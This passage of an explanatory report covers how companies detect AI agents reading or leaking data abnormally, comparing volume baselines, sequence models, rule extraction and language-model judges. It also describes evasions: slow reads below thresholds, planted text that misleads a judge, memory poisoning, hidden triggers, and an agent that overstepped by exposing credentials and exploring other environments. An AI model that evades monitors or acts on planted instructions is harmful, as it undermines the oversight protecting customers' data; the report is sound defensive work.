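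Salesforce planned to have its own testers attack agents in a controlled environment. The testers would know how many attacks they had made, so the exercise could produce a detection rate, at least for the kinds of attack they thought of.

### Why the text of a query is a poor guide

The Salesforce team also created a score for query complexity because they expected thieves to write complicated queries. *[un]prompted March 2026 Talks*, a guide to the conference programme, lists query complexity as one of the detector's two main components, but the speakers reported that they had abandoned it. The agents write the queries, so complexity mostly reflects how someone designed the agent, and a thief can copy a whole table with a very simple query.

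Plain counts, such as how often an agent made calls or accessed sensitive data, gave better signals with much less engineering work. The team also stopped combining several tables of background information about each query and used a single table instead, which cut the model's retraining time to a third.

Query text may still help to describe what kind of agent a company has. A proof of concept in *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (Huang, 2026) used more than 30 features, including query keywords. It grouped agents with similar behaviour using k-means clustering, a standard method, and looked for those that differed significantly from the rest.

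Researchers found the same weakness in query text long before AI agents. In *A Data-Centric Approach to Insider Attack Detection in Database Systems*, Mathew, Petropoulos and colleagues (2010) argued that a detector for employees who misuse their access should look at the data a query returns. They compared this approach with an earlier method that profiled the text of employees' queries.

These two queries to the support agent's customer table illustrate their argument:

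```
SELECT * FROM customers WHERE id = 20817;
SELECT * FROM customers WHERE id > 0;
```

Suppose two queries select every column of the same table and filter on the same column, but one returns a single customer and the other returns all 48,000. A method that records only commands, tables and columns would treat them as identical. Conversely, adding a condition that every record already meets changes a query's text but not its result, so a method that compares text would treat equivalent queries as different.

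Mathew and colleagues summarised the rows that each query returned. For each numeric column, they recorded the minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation. For each text column, they recorded the total number of values and the number of distinct values.

The test used queries from a working graduate admissions system. To imitate someone harvesting data, it included ordinary queries with small changes, such as "or" in place of "and", so that similar text returned very different rows. One scoring method measured a query's overall distance from normal queries, and the other checked each feature separately for values more than three standard deviations from its average.

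| What the detector examined | How it scored a query | Altered queries detected | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query text | Overall distance | 18–26% | 12–16% |
| Query text | Each feature separately | 0–18% | 0–5% |
| All rows returned | Overall distance | 84% | 10.5% |
| All rows returned | Each feature separately | 87% | 22.6% |

The comparison favours the returned rows by design, since the researchers chose alterations that barely changed the query text. Query text also worked fairly well when they tested whether a detector could recognise one role's queries under another role's name. The experiment shows that a query with familiar text can read a large amount of data, but it is no basis for expecting 87% detection of real thefts.

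The false-positive rates are too high for an agent that works all day. If the support agent made one query in each of its 200 daily sessions, a 10.5% rate would mean 21 false alarms a day. Mathew and colleagues also considered the feature-by-feature method's rates too high.

A detector that examines results has to let the database start running the query. To limit the delay, the researchers tried using only the first 20 rows. The feature-by-feature method still detected 87% of altered queries, but the overall-distance method fell to 12%, partly because many queries sorted their results, so the first rows weren't typical. A detector also needs the total number of rows to catch a bulk record read, because it can't tell from the first 20 whether a query returns 20 rows or 48,000.

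### Which measure catches which read

The support agent could copy its customer table in 240 pages or with one query, and the two methods affect the baseline differently.

| Measure | Typical session | Bulk read in 240 pages | Bulk read in one query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database calls | A few | 240 | 1 |
| Records returned | 6 | 48,000 | 48,000 |
| Share of the table read | 0.0125% | 100% | 100% |
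| Columns the agent has never read before | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent can read more customers' records than usual through one large query or many small ones. Counting database calls misses the single large query, and checking for unfamiliar columns misses both cases because the agent is still reading its usual columns. A baseline that measures the number of records read and the share of the table they make up catches both.

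Conversely, volume measures can miss access to sensitive data. If the agent reads the bank details of six customers, the number of records is exactly typical, and only a sensitivity measure would detect the anomaly. An agent's baseline therefore needs at least one measure of volume and one of sensitivity.

### Scoring a session

Salesforce's *Forensic Behavioral Analysis* (2026), a guide for customers who want to build their own detectors, scores a fictitious employee called Emma Martin. She normally views 99 rows a day, with a standard deviation of 36.44. One day she views 4,151, which scores (4,151 − 99) / 36.44, or about 111. Three other checks flag her for moving from lists of her own contacts to lists of everyone's, making 11 requests in under a minute, and opening support cases for the first time. The guide suggests combining the four findings as a weighted sum, with weights that each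 company chooses.

This score works well for someone whose days are similar, but less well for agents, whose sessions are often small and occasionally enormous. One enormous session can distort both the mean and the standard deviation.

Suppose the support agent's baseline covers two weeks, or 2,800 sessions, and one of those sessions read all 48,000 records. That session lifts the mean to more than 20 and the standard deviation to about 907. A later session that reads 2,000 customers is then only about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, so a threshold of 3 doesn't flag it.

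A logarithmic scale and a robust measure of spread avoid this. On a log scale, the distance from 6 records to 60 is the same as from 60 to 600, so the score depends on how many times larger than usual a session is. A robust measure uses the middle of the data, so a few extreme values barely affect it.

The score is

score = (ln x − ln m) / s

where x is the number of records in the session, m is the median for the agent, and s is the spread:

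s = (ln Q3 − ln Q1) / 1.349

Q1 and Q3 mark the ends of the middle half of sessions. The number 1.349 makes s comparable to a standard deviation, because the middle half of a bell-shaped distribution is 1.349 standard deviations wide.

The support agent has a median of 6 records, and its middle half runs from 4 to 9, which gives a spread of (ln 9 − ln 4) / 1.349, or about 0.60.

| Records in the session | Times the median | Score |
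|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 36 | 6 | 3.0 |
| 2,000 | 333 | 9.7 |
| 48,000 | 8,000 | 15.0 |

A session of 20 records is large but not alarming; a customer might be writing on behalf of a whole family, for example. Without the logarithm, the same median and middle half would give this session a score of 3.8 and raise an alert at a threshold of 3. With the logarithm, its score stays below the threshold, and the bulk read is still far outside the usual range.

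If the logarithms followed a bell curve, about one session in 740 would score above 3 by chance. At 200 sessions a day, that is roughly one false alarm every four days. Real traffic probably has many more large sessions than there would be under a bell curve, as the very uneven conversations at Ant Group suggest. A company could instead use the agent's past sessions to choose a threshold that an acceptable number of harmless ones would have crossed.

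Very regular accounts need separate treatment. The sample code in Salesforce's guide gives a score of zero to any account with a standard deviation of zero. If the nightly export had read exactly 48,000 records every night, it could read twice as many the next night and still score zero. The log score has a similar problem, because s is zero if the middle half of an agent's sessions all read the same number of records. A company can set a minimum spread, or use a fixed rule that flags any change in a batch job's volume.

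### Slow reads

A score for each session can't catch a thief who takes a little at a time.

Suppose someone has the support agent's token and wants the whole customer table. Every day, 20 sessions read 26 records each instead of 6. Each session scores about 2.4, so none raises an alert. Together they take 400 extra records a day, which would cover all 48,000 customers in 120 days.

A daily total might not raise an alert either. If the agent normally reads about 1,200 records a day, with a standard deviation of 200, then a day with 1,600 records is two standard deviations above the mean.

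The excess becomes clearer over a longer period. After n days the thief has taken 400 × n extra records. If busy and quiet days come at random, the standard deviation of the total grows more slowly, to 200 × √n. The score for the running total is therefore 2 × √n, which is 2 after one day and 6 after nine. Sallam, in *Anomaly Detection Techniques for the Protection of Database Systems Against Insider Threats*, also argues for tracking users' actions across time, because a theft may consist of many steps that look suspicious only when taken together.

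But busy days often occur in a row. A faulty product could keep customers writing in for two weeks, and the total would rise because the agent opens the same customers' records repeatedly. A running count of distinct records includes each customer only once.

Suppose the agent normally reads the records of 9,000 different customers in 30 days, with a standard deviation of 500. The thief works through the table at 400 customers a day. The agent would have read some of these customers' records anyway, so the theft adds about 325 new customers a day to the count. The count passes three standard deviations above normal on the fifth day, when the thief has copied about 2,000 records, or 4% of the table. After 30 days the count is about 18,750, which is 19.5 standard deviations above normal.

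A company can also compare this count with the number of customers who contacted support. If 9,000 people wrote in and the agent opened 18,750 customers' records, someone should ask why, even if the agent has no history to compare with.

The comparison period matters too. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends baselines that move with the agent's recent behaviour, using weekly windows for agents under active development and monthly or longer ones for stable agents. AWS warns that a baseline nobody updates after launch will eventually flag every day as unusual. But with a weekly baseline, 1,600 records a day would count as normal within a week or so, and the thief could then take more. Also comparing against an older period makes this gradual rise visible.

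The 30-day count won't catch a thief who copies records slowly enough. Taking 20 records a day would raise it by only about one standard deviation, although copying the whole table at that rate would take more than six years. The count also does little to catch a thief who wants only 50 particular customers' records, so the company still needs the measures of sensitivity.

### Are agents more predictable than people?

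According to the third-party summary of their talk, the Salesforce team argues that agents are more predictable than people because each is built for a constrained purpose, so baselines for agents should produce fewer false alarms than baselines for users alone. *Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents*, a related page by the same third party, repeats the claim. Neither source gives false-positive rates for the two kinds of baseline, so the claim rests on the team's experience.

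Other practitioners emphasise how much an agent's behaviour can vary. According to slides about a deployment, presented at the 2026 MLSys conference on machine-learning systems, a simple request "can spiral into complex actions". In the example given, an agent couldn't sign in because a certificate had expired. It should have asked the user to sign in again, but instead it exposed credentials, set off alarms on the computer, found access keys and started exploring other development environments.

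These positions differ partly because they compare agents with different things. An agent can be more predictable than a person and less predictable than a batch job. The Salesforce agents also have custom-built business roles, while the agent in the slides worked in a software development environment, where it could reach many more tools.

How predictable an agent is probably depends more on its job than on whether it uses a language model. A support agent that looks up one customer at a time may choose different steps in every session, but the number and type of records it reads stay within a narrow range. The same should be true of agents that process invoices, book appointments or sort incoming email. Coding agents, research agents and general office assistants are less predictable because each new request can require different data and tools.

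Datadog's *Profiling coding agents via tool calls* supports this distinction. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, examined 656 runs of coding agents using three Claude models. The number, order and variety of tool calls were enough to flag misbehaviour with 100% precision on well-defined tasks, but the method failed on vague ones. It also missed some misbehaviour despite its high precision, because 30% of the misaligned runs looked completely normal until someone compared their outputs.

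A company can use the spread to measure how predictable its agents are. Suppose the middle half of a research agent's sessions read between 10 and 2,000 records, with a median of 141. Its spread is about 3.9, compared with 0.60 for the support agent. If the research agent reads all 48,000 customer records, the session scores only about 1.5.

A volume baseline is nearly useless for an agent like this. The company could keep a separate baseline for each type of request, such as a question about one customer or a report on a whole region. It could also rely more on narrow permissions and fixed limits, or check whether the agent's actions fit its task.

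### New and short-lived agents

A new agent has no history, so it needs a warm-up period. According to *Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents*, no published study has established how long that period should be. The Salesforce team uses 14 days, and AWS recommends collecting data for two to four weeks.

The number of sessions probably matters at least as much as the number of days. In 14 days, the support agent completes 2,800 sessions, which is plenty for a median, but an agent that runs twice a week completes only four. Even a busy agent's first 14 days may not include the end of a month or quarter, when its normal work could be much heavier. It makes sense to require both a minimum number of sessions and a minimum number of days, and to treat the first quarter-end with some caution.

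Meanwhile, the new agent can borrow a baseline from agents built from the same template or doing the same job. As its own sessions accumulate, the company can give them more weight:

ln m = (n × ln m₁ + k × ln m₀) / (n + k)

Here m₀ is the template's median, m₁ is the new agent's median, n is the number of sessions the new agent has completed, and k is the number of sessions the template's history counts for. Suppose the template's median is 6 records, the new agent's is 12, and the company sets k at 50.

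| Sessions completed | Blended median |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 6.7 |
| 50 | 8.5 |
| 200 | 10.4 |

Ten unusual sessions barely change the baseline, but 200 mostly replace it. The company would need to blend the spread in a similar way.

An agent that exists for only ten minutes stays in the first rows of this table, so its baseline has to come almost entirely from other agents of the same kind. Each finished session can add to their shared history.

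Borrowing another agent's baseline works only if the two agents are similar. Two companies could build agents from the same support template, then connect one to a list of shops and the other to medical records. An agent doing the same job in the same organisation is likely to provide a better baseline than one that only shares a template.

### A new model, prompt or tool

An established baseline can suddenly become wrong if someone changes the agent's instructions or a model setting, as the Berkeley experiment and tests by Yuan and colleagues showed.

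A company can log the versions of the model, prompt and tools with every session and keep a baseline for each combination. If the number of records per session doubles on the day of an update, an analyst can compare the old version with the new one. AWS similarly recommends showing changes in behaviour alongside changes in models and configuration.

A new version of an agent shouldn't start with an empty baseline. If a team updates the agent's prompt every week and each update starts a new 14-day warm-up, the warm-up never ends. An attacker who can edit the prompt could also use an edit to reset the baseline. The team can avoid both problems by starting from the previous version's baseline and gradually blending in new sessions.

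A company may also be able to measure a new version of its agent before release. Mathew and colleagues suggest that when a database has changed a lot, its owner can run past legitimate queries on the new data and retrain the detector on the results. Similarly, the company could run the new version of its agent on a few hundred old tasks in a test environment. This would show whether the update changes how many records the agent reads, though old tasks won't cover requests that people make only because the agent has improved.

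When an agent's job changes, it needs a new baseline as well as a new version number. Salesforce's guide recommends resetting a user's baseline after a change of role, or checking the user against the pattern expected for the new role. If the support agent starts preparing sales reports, its old limit of a few dozen records is no longer very useful, and the behaviour of agents that already prepare sales reports would be a better starting point.

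### Misuse during warm-up

The median and middle half give some protection against misuse that begins before the baseline is reliable. If 5% of the support agent's first sessions are bulk reads, they hardly change, while the mean rises to about 2,400 records. But if the agent is misconfigured from its first day and reads the full table in every session, the median will be 48,000 records.

The company therefore needs fixed limits based on the agent's job rather than its history. For a new support agent, these might be 100 records in a session, 3,000 different customers in a week, and no access to bank details. Salesforce's guide recommends fixed-rule policies, such as blocking access to lists above a set size, when enforcement must be immediate, because Salesforce's built-in anomaly detection can take hours.

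Someone who knows the agent's job should also review the baseline before the company relies on it. A median of 500 records per session would be strange for an agent that answers individual customers, even if all of its sessions are close to that number.

The fixed limits can stay in place afterwards, perhaps with different numbers. A limit of 3,000 customers a week would catch a sudden bulk read even if the baseline had drifted upwards, and it would restrict an agent whose normal behaviour is too varied for a useful score.

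## Can a detector judge the order and purpose of an agent's actions?

Suppose the support agent runs two sessions that each read six customer records. In one, it then answers the customer who wrote in, and in the other, it emails the records to an address outside the company. A baseline that counts records gives both sessions the same score. Counting can also cause false alarms. If a manager asks which customers bought a recalled product, the agent may need to read all 48,000 records, and the score that catches a theft will also flag her request.

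To separate these sessions, a detector has to consider the order or purpose of the actions. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies, nine of which propose ways to detect anomalies in an agent's trace. Three turn the trace into signals, such as the sequence of actions. The other six compare it with the task, the behaviour expected of the agent or a set of safety requirements. Only four of the nine can work while the agent is still running, so the other five would find the outside email after the agent had sent it.

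### Which step usually comes next

A simple sequence model counts what an agent did after each kind of step and turns the counts into probabilities. This is a Markov chain, a model in which the next step depends only on the current one. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) applies it to agent traces with the formula

probability = (c + 1) / (n + k)

where c is how often the second step followed the first, n is how often any step followed the first, and k is the number of possible next steps. Adding one to each count keeps a step that hasn't happened yet from having a probability of zero.

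Suppose the support agent's log contains 994 examples of what it did after each of three kinds of step, and there are six possible next steps. The agent has never emailed an outside address, so the probability that it does so after any one of the three is (0 + 1) / (994 + 6), or 0.001.

| Current step | Search | Read a record | Reply to customer | Email outside address | Finish | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
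| Search | 0.150 | 0.800 | 0.030 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Read a record | 0.100 | 0.700 | 0.190 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| Reply to customer | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.001 | 0.890 | 0.009 |

The detector flags any step whose probability is below a threshold, a rule that *An Efficient Anomaly Detection Framework for Wireless Sensor Networks Using Markov Process* (2025) uses for sensor readings. With a threshold of 0.002, the session that answers the customer passes because its least likely step has a probability of 0.19. The detector does flag a step in the session that emails the records outside the company.

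The sequence model would miss a theft of the whole table through the agent's usual read tool, though. Such a theft consists almost entirely of repeated reads, and each step from one read to the next has a probability of 0.7 however often the agent repeats it. Multiplying the probabilities along the session doesn't help much, because the product depends mostly on the session's length. An ordinary session with six reads comes to 0.023, and one with 20 reads to about 0.00015. A company would therefore need both the sequence model and a volume baseline.

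Real agents are also less regular than this table. *Taxi* (2026) divides the work of agents that examine suspicious code into 29 kinds of behaviour. The uncertainty about the next behaviour is about 4.2 bits if the current one is unknown, equivalent to choosing among 18 equally likely options. Knowing the current behaviour lowers it to 3.3 bits, or about ten options, and also knowing the previous one lowers it by at most 0.02 bits more. So the simple Markov chain loses little by ignoring earlier steps, but the next step is still hard to predict, and many harmless steps will look rare.

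The usual order of actions also depends on the language model. In the same study, agents using Claude and DeepSeek consulted a tool about vulnerability patterns just before reaching a verdict, while those using Gemini models rarely did. Changing the model can therefore make this kind of baseline unreliable too.

*SafetyDrift* (2026) applies a Markov model to risk instead of tool calls, sorting each moment of a session into one of five risk levels. In 285 labelled traces, an agent in the safe state had a 54% chance of staying there on the next step and a 32% chance of moving to mild risk. From mild risk, it had a 13% chance of going straight to a violation. An alert at the mild stage would come early, but usually no violation would follow on the next step. The alert would be even less precise on ordinary company traffic, which is presumably much safer than these traces.

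*ChainWatch* (2026) uses a hidden Markov model to estimate which of six stages an attack has reached. The stage is not directly visible, so the model infers it from tool calls, each described by 20 measurements. The model assigns a higher probability to moving forward through the stages than to moving back, and a low probability to jumping more than two stages. These probabilities were set by hand and have not yet been estimated from labelled traces.

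### A sequence model that also looks at the task

A neural network can learn longer patterns than a Markov chain, and it can take the task into account. In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) trained a small network on 5,752 harmless traces and the tasks they belonged to. The network learned which traces suit which tasks and how the steps in a trace normally fit together.

To make anomalies for the test, Advani asked GPT-5 to insert one to three wrong steps into harmless traces. In one example, an agent working on a family's phone plans also searches for new applications to download. The network caught 91% of the altered traces with a precision of 94%. Methods that averaged the steps and ignored their order had F1 scores of 0.53 to 0.69, compared with 0.92 for the network.

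The test had 1,000 harmless traces and 836 altered ones, so these figures imply a false-positive rate of about 5%. At that rate, the support agent's 200 daily sessions would produce ten false alarms a day, which is a lot for one agent.

The F1 score fell from 0.96 on traces with two to five steps to 0.87 on those with 11 or more. Advani attributes the drop to the network's design, which compresses every trace into a summary of the same size. This is a problem for agent traffic, where the largest sessions can run to hundreds of steps.

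### Rules drawn from normal traces

A company can also turn normal traces into explicit rules that an analyst can read. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), from the National University of Singapore and Ant Group, describes a detector that does this automatically. The detector uses the order, inputs and outputs of tool calls, which a gateway between the agent and its tools can record without access to the agent's prompts or reasoning.

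One test agent directs patients to hospital departments. It fetches a list of symptom keywords, uses a second tool to recommend departments, and then gets a checklist from each one. For a patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort, it might contact orthopaedics and psychiatry in either order.

TraceAegis sorts the tools into levels. The keyword tool always comes first, so it is on level 1. The recommendation tool is on level 2, and the departments share level 3 because they appear in either order. TraceAegis then splits each trace into units that run down the levels. The patient's visit becomes two units, one ending in orthopaedics and the other in psychiatry, no matter which department the agent contacted first.

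A language model then writes a rule for each unit. If an agent sends a patient with knee pain to orthopaedics in one trace and a patient with arm pain there in another, the combined rule is that patients with knee or arm pain go to orthopaedics.

When a new trace arrives, TraceAegis first checks the order. If it has never seen one of the units before, it flags the trace. If all the units are familiar, a language model checks whether their contents fit the rules. The model treats different wordings of a condition, such as "chest pain" and "chest discomfort", as the same. A session that sends a patient with back pain to psychiatry passes the order check but should fail the content check.

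The researchers tested this on the hospital agent and on one that handles purchasing requests. For each agent they generated 1,300 harmless traces and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal traces had unfamiliar sequences, caused by improper requests or malicious tool responses. The other half had familiar sequences with the wrong contents, such as sending a request for an audit service to the equipment division.

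They also gave language models the same traces without the rules. The paper doesn't include false-positive rates, so the ones below are calculated from its published precision and recall.

| Model and agent | Caught by the model alone | Caught with TraceAegis | False-positive rate, model alone | False-positive rate, TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, hospital | 78% | 97% | 2% | 8% |
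| GPT-OSS-120B, purchasing | 49% | 93% | 2% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3, hospital | 78% | 96% | 5% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, purchasing | 76% | 93% | 4% | 7% |

The rules caught many more anomalies, but in three of the four cases they also raised more false alarms. They helped most with familiar sequences. GPT-OSS-120B alone caught only 13 of the 150 purchasing traces that had the right order but the wrong contents, while TraceAegis caught 130. A model without information about which division handles audits has little basis for flagging a request sent to the wrong one.

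The TraceAegis paper, which Ant Group co-authored, provides some evidence from outside the laboratory. During an authorised exercise at a technology company, testers attacked an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. In one attack, they hid a payload in a configuration file, and when the agent fetched the file, it began writing its report before running its final checks. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 such attacks. Liu, Ruan and colleagues don't report how many harmless sessions it flagged during the exercise.

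All three agents follow a largely fixed workflow, which suits the method. An agent that answers open-ended questions from a database would keep producing sequences that were not in TraceAegis's training data, and the order check would flag them. The method also assumes that new traces can add relationships between tools but never remove one. If a harmful session got into the training data, TraceAegis would keep accepting its sequence until somebody rebuilt the rules without that session.

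### A language model as judge

Rules from past traces can show that an agent sent a request to an unusual place, but not whether the user wanted it sent there. A judging model can compare the user's instruction with what the agent did. For example, even without past data on the email assistant that exported customer records, it could detect that the user had only asked for an inbox summary. It can also recognise that a question about a product recall justifies reading the whole customer table.

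Google announced a product of this kind, Agent Anomaly Detection, in April 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* describes it as a combination of statistical models and a language model that acts as a judge. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, it works in three layers:

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
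| Lightweight detectors | Use fast statistical and machine-learning models to pick out unusual sessions |
| Anomaly analysis | Reasons over the traces of those sessions, gives a verdict and explains it in plain language |
| Invocation-level analysis | Examines individual tool calls, their parameters and the history around them |

In the email example, the first layer might flag the session because an email assistant rarely exports anything. The second would compare the export with the request, and the third would identify the export call and its parameters. According to Google Cloud's reference pages, a finding includes a confidence score from 0 to 1 for the session, along with references to the detectors that fired and the tool calls involved.

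The first layer exists mainly to save money, since running a language model on every session is expensive. It can also reduce false alarms. Suppose it passes 2% of the example company's 200,000 daily sessions to the judge, which wrongly flags 6% of the harmless ones. The judge then raises about 240 false alarms a day, instead of the 12,000 it would raise if it checked every session. Its error rate would probably be higher than 6% on the sessions it receives, because the first layer selects those that look unusual.

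However, the judge only reviews sessions that the first layer flags as unusual. If that layer relied on volume, it might not flag the session that read six records and emailed them outside the company, even though a judge would easily recognise it.

Google's analysis also runs separately from the agent so it doesn't slow the agent down. Its verdict comes in what Google calls near real time, which may still be after the agent has sent the email. Wang, Sun and colleagues cover some research methods that instead assess a tool call before the agent makes it.

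Companies can also define their own anomalies. MuleSoft, a software company that Salesforce owns, has built-in detection for personal data leaks, privilege escalation and prompt injection, and customers can add a rule by describing the anomaly in a prompt. Writing a description is much easier than training a detector, but nobody knows how well a new description works until someone tests it on real sessions.

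Google's overview gives no detection or false-positive rates, so the best numbers on models that judge agents' actions come from researchers. Advani also gave the altered traces to several general-purpose models. The percentages in the last column are again calculated from the published figures.

| Detector | Altered traces caught | Precision | Time per trace | Implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
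| Trajectory Guard | 91% | 94% | 0.03 seconds | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 98% | 93% | 0.60 seconds | 6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 97% | 89% | 0.74 seconds | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 94% | 77% | 0.56 seconds | 23% |

The judges caught more than the trained network did, without any training on these agents, but they were slower and less precise. None of the models in this test or in the TraceAegis test is among the strongest of 2026. A newer model would probably do better, although it would still need the company's own rules, such as who handles audits.

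### Should the detector read prompts?

Google's product works only if the company's logs capture the contents of prompts and responses, while Salesforce's team can't read them because they are customers' data. Both positions are reasonable. Prompts can be very private, and a detector that stores and analyses them creates another copy for someone to steal. (Google doesn't analyse any agent's logs until the customer enables the service for it.)

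The argument for reading prompts is that the rest of the log may not be enough to explain what happened. *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents*, by Levine, Lejeail and Mooney, says that application logs at Datadog may record an agent's final call to a service without showing which prompt or retrieved content led to it.

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) measured how much worse a detector performs when it ignores content. The main test used 605 harmless agent sessions and 3,797 attacked ones, in which someone had changed what the agent sent to a tool, what the tool sent back, or both. One version of the detector used only metadata, such as the tool's name and the length of its response, while the other used the text of the tool calls and responses.

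Zavrak compared detection using metadata with detection using content. Each score is the chance that a random attacked session looks more suspicious than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. A neural network scored 0.64 with metadata and 0.92 with content. A simpler method that combines many decision trees scored 0.98 with content, catching 93% of the attacks and wrongly flagging 7% of harmless sessions.

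Salesforce's approach can still work for some attacks, because a volume baseline doesn't need content to catch a bulk record read. The attacks in the test mostly left the number and type of tool calls unchanged, which is the worst case for metadata. The test suggests that metadata won't catch an attacker who replaces one file path or account number with another. Even the content-based network caught only 37% of attacks that changed just the agent's input to a tool.

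Avoiding prompts doesn't fully protect customers' data either. Zavrak's better detector and TraceAegis both read tool responses, and when the support agent opens a customer's record, the tool response is that record. A company could limit the exposure by running the judging model on its own systems and showing it only sessions flagged by a filter that doesn't read their content. But the company would still have to store the text of every session, at least briefly, because it can't know in advance which ones will be flagged.

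### Unfamiliar tasks and agents

A detector may score well in a test because it has memorised the tasks. If every attacked session in the training data involves a calendar, the detector can learn to treat calendar use as a sign of attack. Zavrak checked for this by comparing a random division of the data, in which the same tasks appeared in both training and testing, with a stricter one, in which the test contained only new tasks.

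| Data used by the detector | Score on familiar tasks | Score on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Content | 0.99 | 0.89 |

Most of the metadata detector's apparent skill came from recognising tasks. The content detector held up better, but it may partly have learned one language model's writing style, because all the attacks came from a single model while the harmless sessions came from eight. On a second collection, with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the best method scored only 0.78 and wrongly flagged 21% of harmless sessions. Zavrak also cites an earlier detector that wrongly flagged 66.7% of harmless data.

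Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, tested a judging model on finding mistakes rather than attacks. They took about 31,700 correct traces, made a faulty copy of each, and trained a small language model to find the faults. The faults included reasoning errors, pointless loops and agents carrying on after finishing their task.

Before training, the model caught 69% of the faulty traces and correctly identified and explained the faulty step in under 6% of them. Training raised these figures to 82% and 54%. The researchers then trained another copy without any examples of household-robot tasks and tested it on those tasks. Its F1 for detecting faults was 83%, almost the same as for a model trained on them, but it found the correct faulty step only 38% of the time, compared with 53% for the other model.

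This is encouraging, but the same process inserted the faults in every kind of work, so the model may have partly learned to recognise inserted faults. Half of the traces were faulty, so precision would be far lower in real traffic, where faults are rarer.

Advani's network was tested on two outside collections of less artificial problems. It caught 86% of the attacks in one and 92% of the failures in groups of agents in the other. Neither collection contained harmless traces, so the tests couldn't measure false alarms, and a detector that flagged everything would have caught 100%.

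### Text that misleads the judge

An attacker could mislead a judging model with planted text, which wouldn't affect a count of records. If the judge reads the full trace, it also reads any instructions planted there for the agent. An attacker who expects a judge could add a claim that the security team has approved the export, and the judge might then treat the export as authorised.

The company can give the judge only the user's request and the agent's tool calls, leaving out whatever the agent read. This gives the attacker fewer places to put a message to the judge, although an agent under the attacker's control could still include one in a tool call. It also removes the best evidence of a planted instruction. The judge could still detect that the export didn't fit the request, which may be enough to raise an alert, and an analyst could look for the cause afterwards.

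### Harm that fits the task

Suppose a sales manager who is about to join a competitor asks an agent for a list of the company's largest customers. She has permission to see it, and her colleagues request similar lists. The agent carries out the request in a normal order of steps, the contents of those steps fit the rules, and its actions match the task. A judge that compares the actions with the request can't detect the problem, because the problem is the request itself. To detect it, the company would need information from outside the trace, such as her resignation letter.

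Chu (2026) points out in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that actions that are each authorised can also cause harm in combination. If the actions belong to different sessions, a judge that reads one session at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them. Chu gives the example of a document, found in a routine web search, that corrupts an agent's long-term memory and changes what the agent does in an unrelated session weeks later. There may be no detectable anomaly in either session. The survey covers 116 papers up to April 2026, and none of the benchmarks in it tests attacks that build up across sessions.

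Some faults don't appear in an agent's behaviour at first. An agent might carry a planted instruction that takes effect only when a certain customer writes in. Until then, its traces match those of a sound agent, so a detector that reads only traces has to give both the same score. Finding the instruction earlier would require inspecting the agent's prompt, memory or model.

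## Which alerts suit an agent, and what should happen when one fires?

An agent can read too much, read the wrong things, send data to the wrong place, or join other agents in doing harm when each agent's part looks harmless by itself. No single alert covers all of these. The windows and responses below would suit the support agent, but a research agent would need different ones.

| Alert | What it measures | Time window | Likely false alarms | First response |
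|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records read per session | Different customer records the database returns | One session, counted as it runs | A question about many customers, such as a product recall | Pause the session and ask a person |
| Share of a table read | Different records read, divided by the table's size | One session, and the past 30 days | Small tables, end-of-quarter work | Slow the agent down and review |
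| First use of a sensitive field | A field, such as bank details, that this agent has not read before | Each read, against 90 days of history | A new task, a renamed field | Hold the read and ask a person |
| First use of a tool or destination | A tool or address that is new to this agent | Each call, against 90 days of history | A software update, a new supplier | Hold the call and ask the agent's owner |
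| Repeated refused access | Requests the access-control system turns down | Ten minutes | An expired token, a changed permission, a retry loop | Slow the agent down, then pause the session |
| Read followed by an outbound transfer | Data leaving the company after the session has read customer records | The rest of the session | Replies to customers, agreed exports | Hold the transfer and ask a person |
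| Access to a decoy record | Any read of an invented customer | Each read | Broad searches, reports on the whole table | Pause the session, and revoke the token if nobody can explain the read |
| Several agents acting in step | The number of agents that make the same unusual move | One hour, and several days | An update or a breakdown that affects them all | Page a responder, who can pause the whole group |

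Some of these alerts need an extra condition. An agent that opens five rows of a ten-row list of shops has read half the table, so the alert for the share of a table read should apply only above some minimum number of records. The transfer alert should ignore replies to the customer who wrote in, or it would fire in nearly every support session.

A decoy is a record that no real task needs. Suppose the company scatters 48 invented customers through its table of 48,000. Invented customers never write in, so an ordinary support session has no reason to open one. If someone reads n records at random, the chance of opening at least one decoy is

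chance = 1 − (1 − n / 48,000)⁴⁸

The chance of opening a decoy is 10% for 100 records, 51% for 700 and 87% for 2,000. The thief from the earlier example, who copies 400 new customers a day, would have an 87% chance of opening one within five days. The nightly export opens all 48 decoys, so the company has to exclude it from the alert, and staff have to leave the decoys out of sales figures and mailings.

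SANS, a security-training organisation, recommends using many decoys, including fake identities and credentials, because agents can't easily tell them from real ones. SANS doesn't give a measured detection rate.

### Fixed limits and learned thresholds

A fixed limit is a number someone chooses, such as 100 records per session. It works from the agent's first day, and an analyst can explain in one sentence why it stopped something. A thief can't raise it gradually, as they could with a baseline that follows recent behaviour.

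However, somebody has to choose the threshold, and one threshold won't suit every agent. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* warns that generic thresholds produce either false alarms or missed detections. It suggests counting outgoing emails and reads across different customers for a support agent, but code changes and commands for a coding agent.

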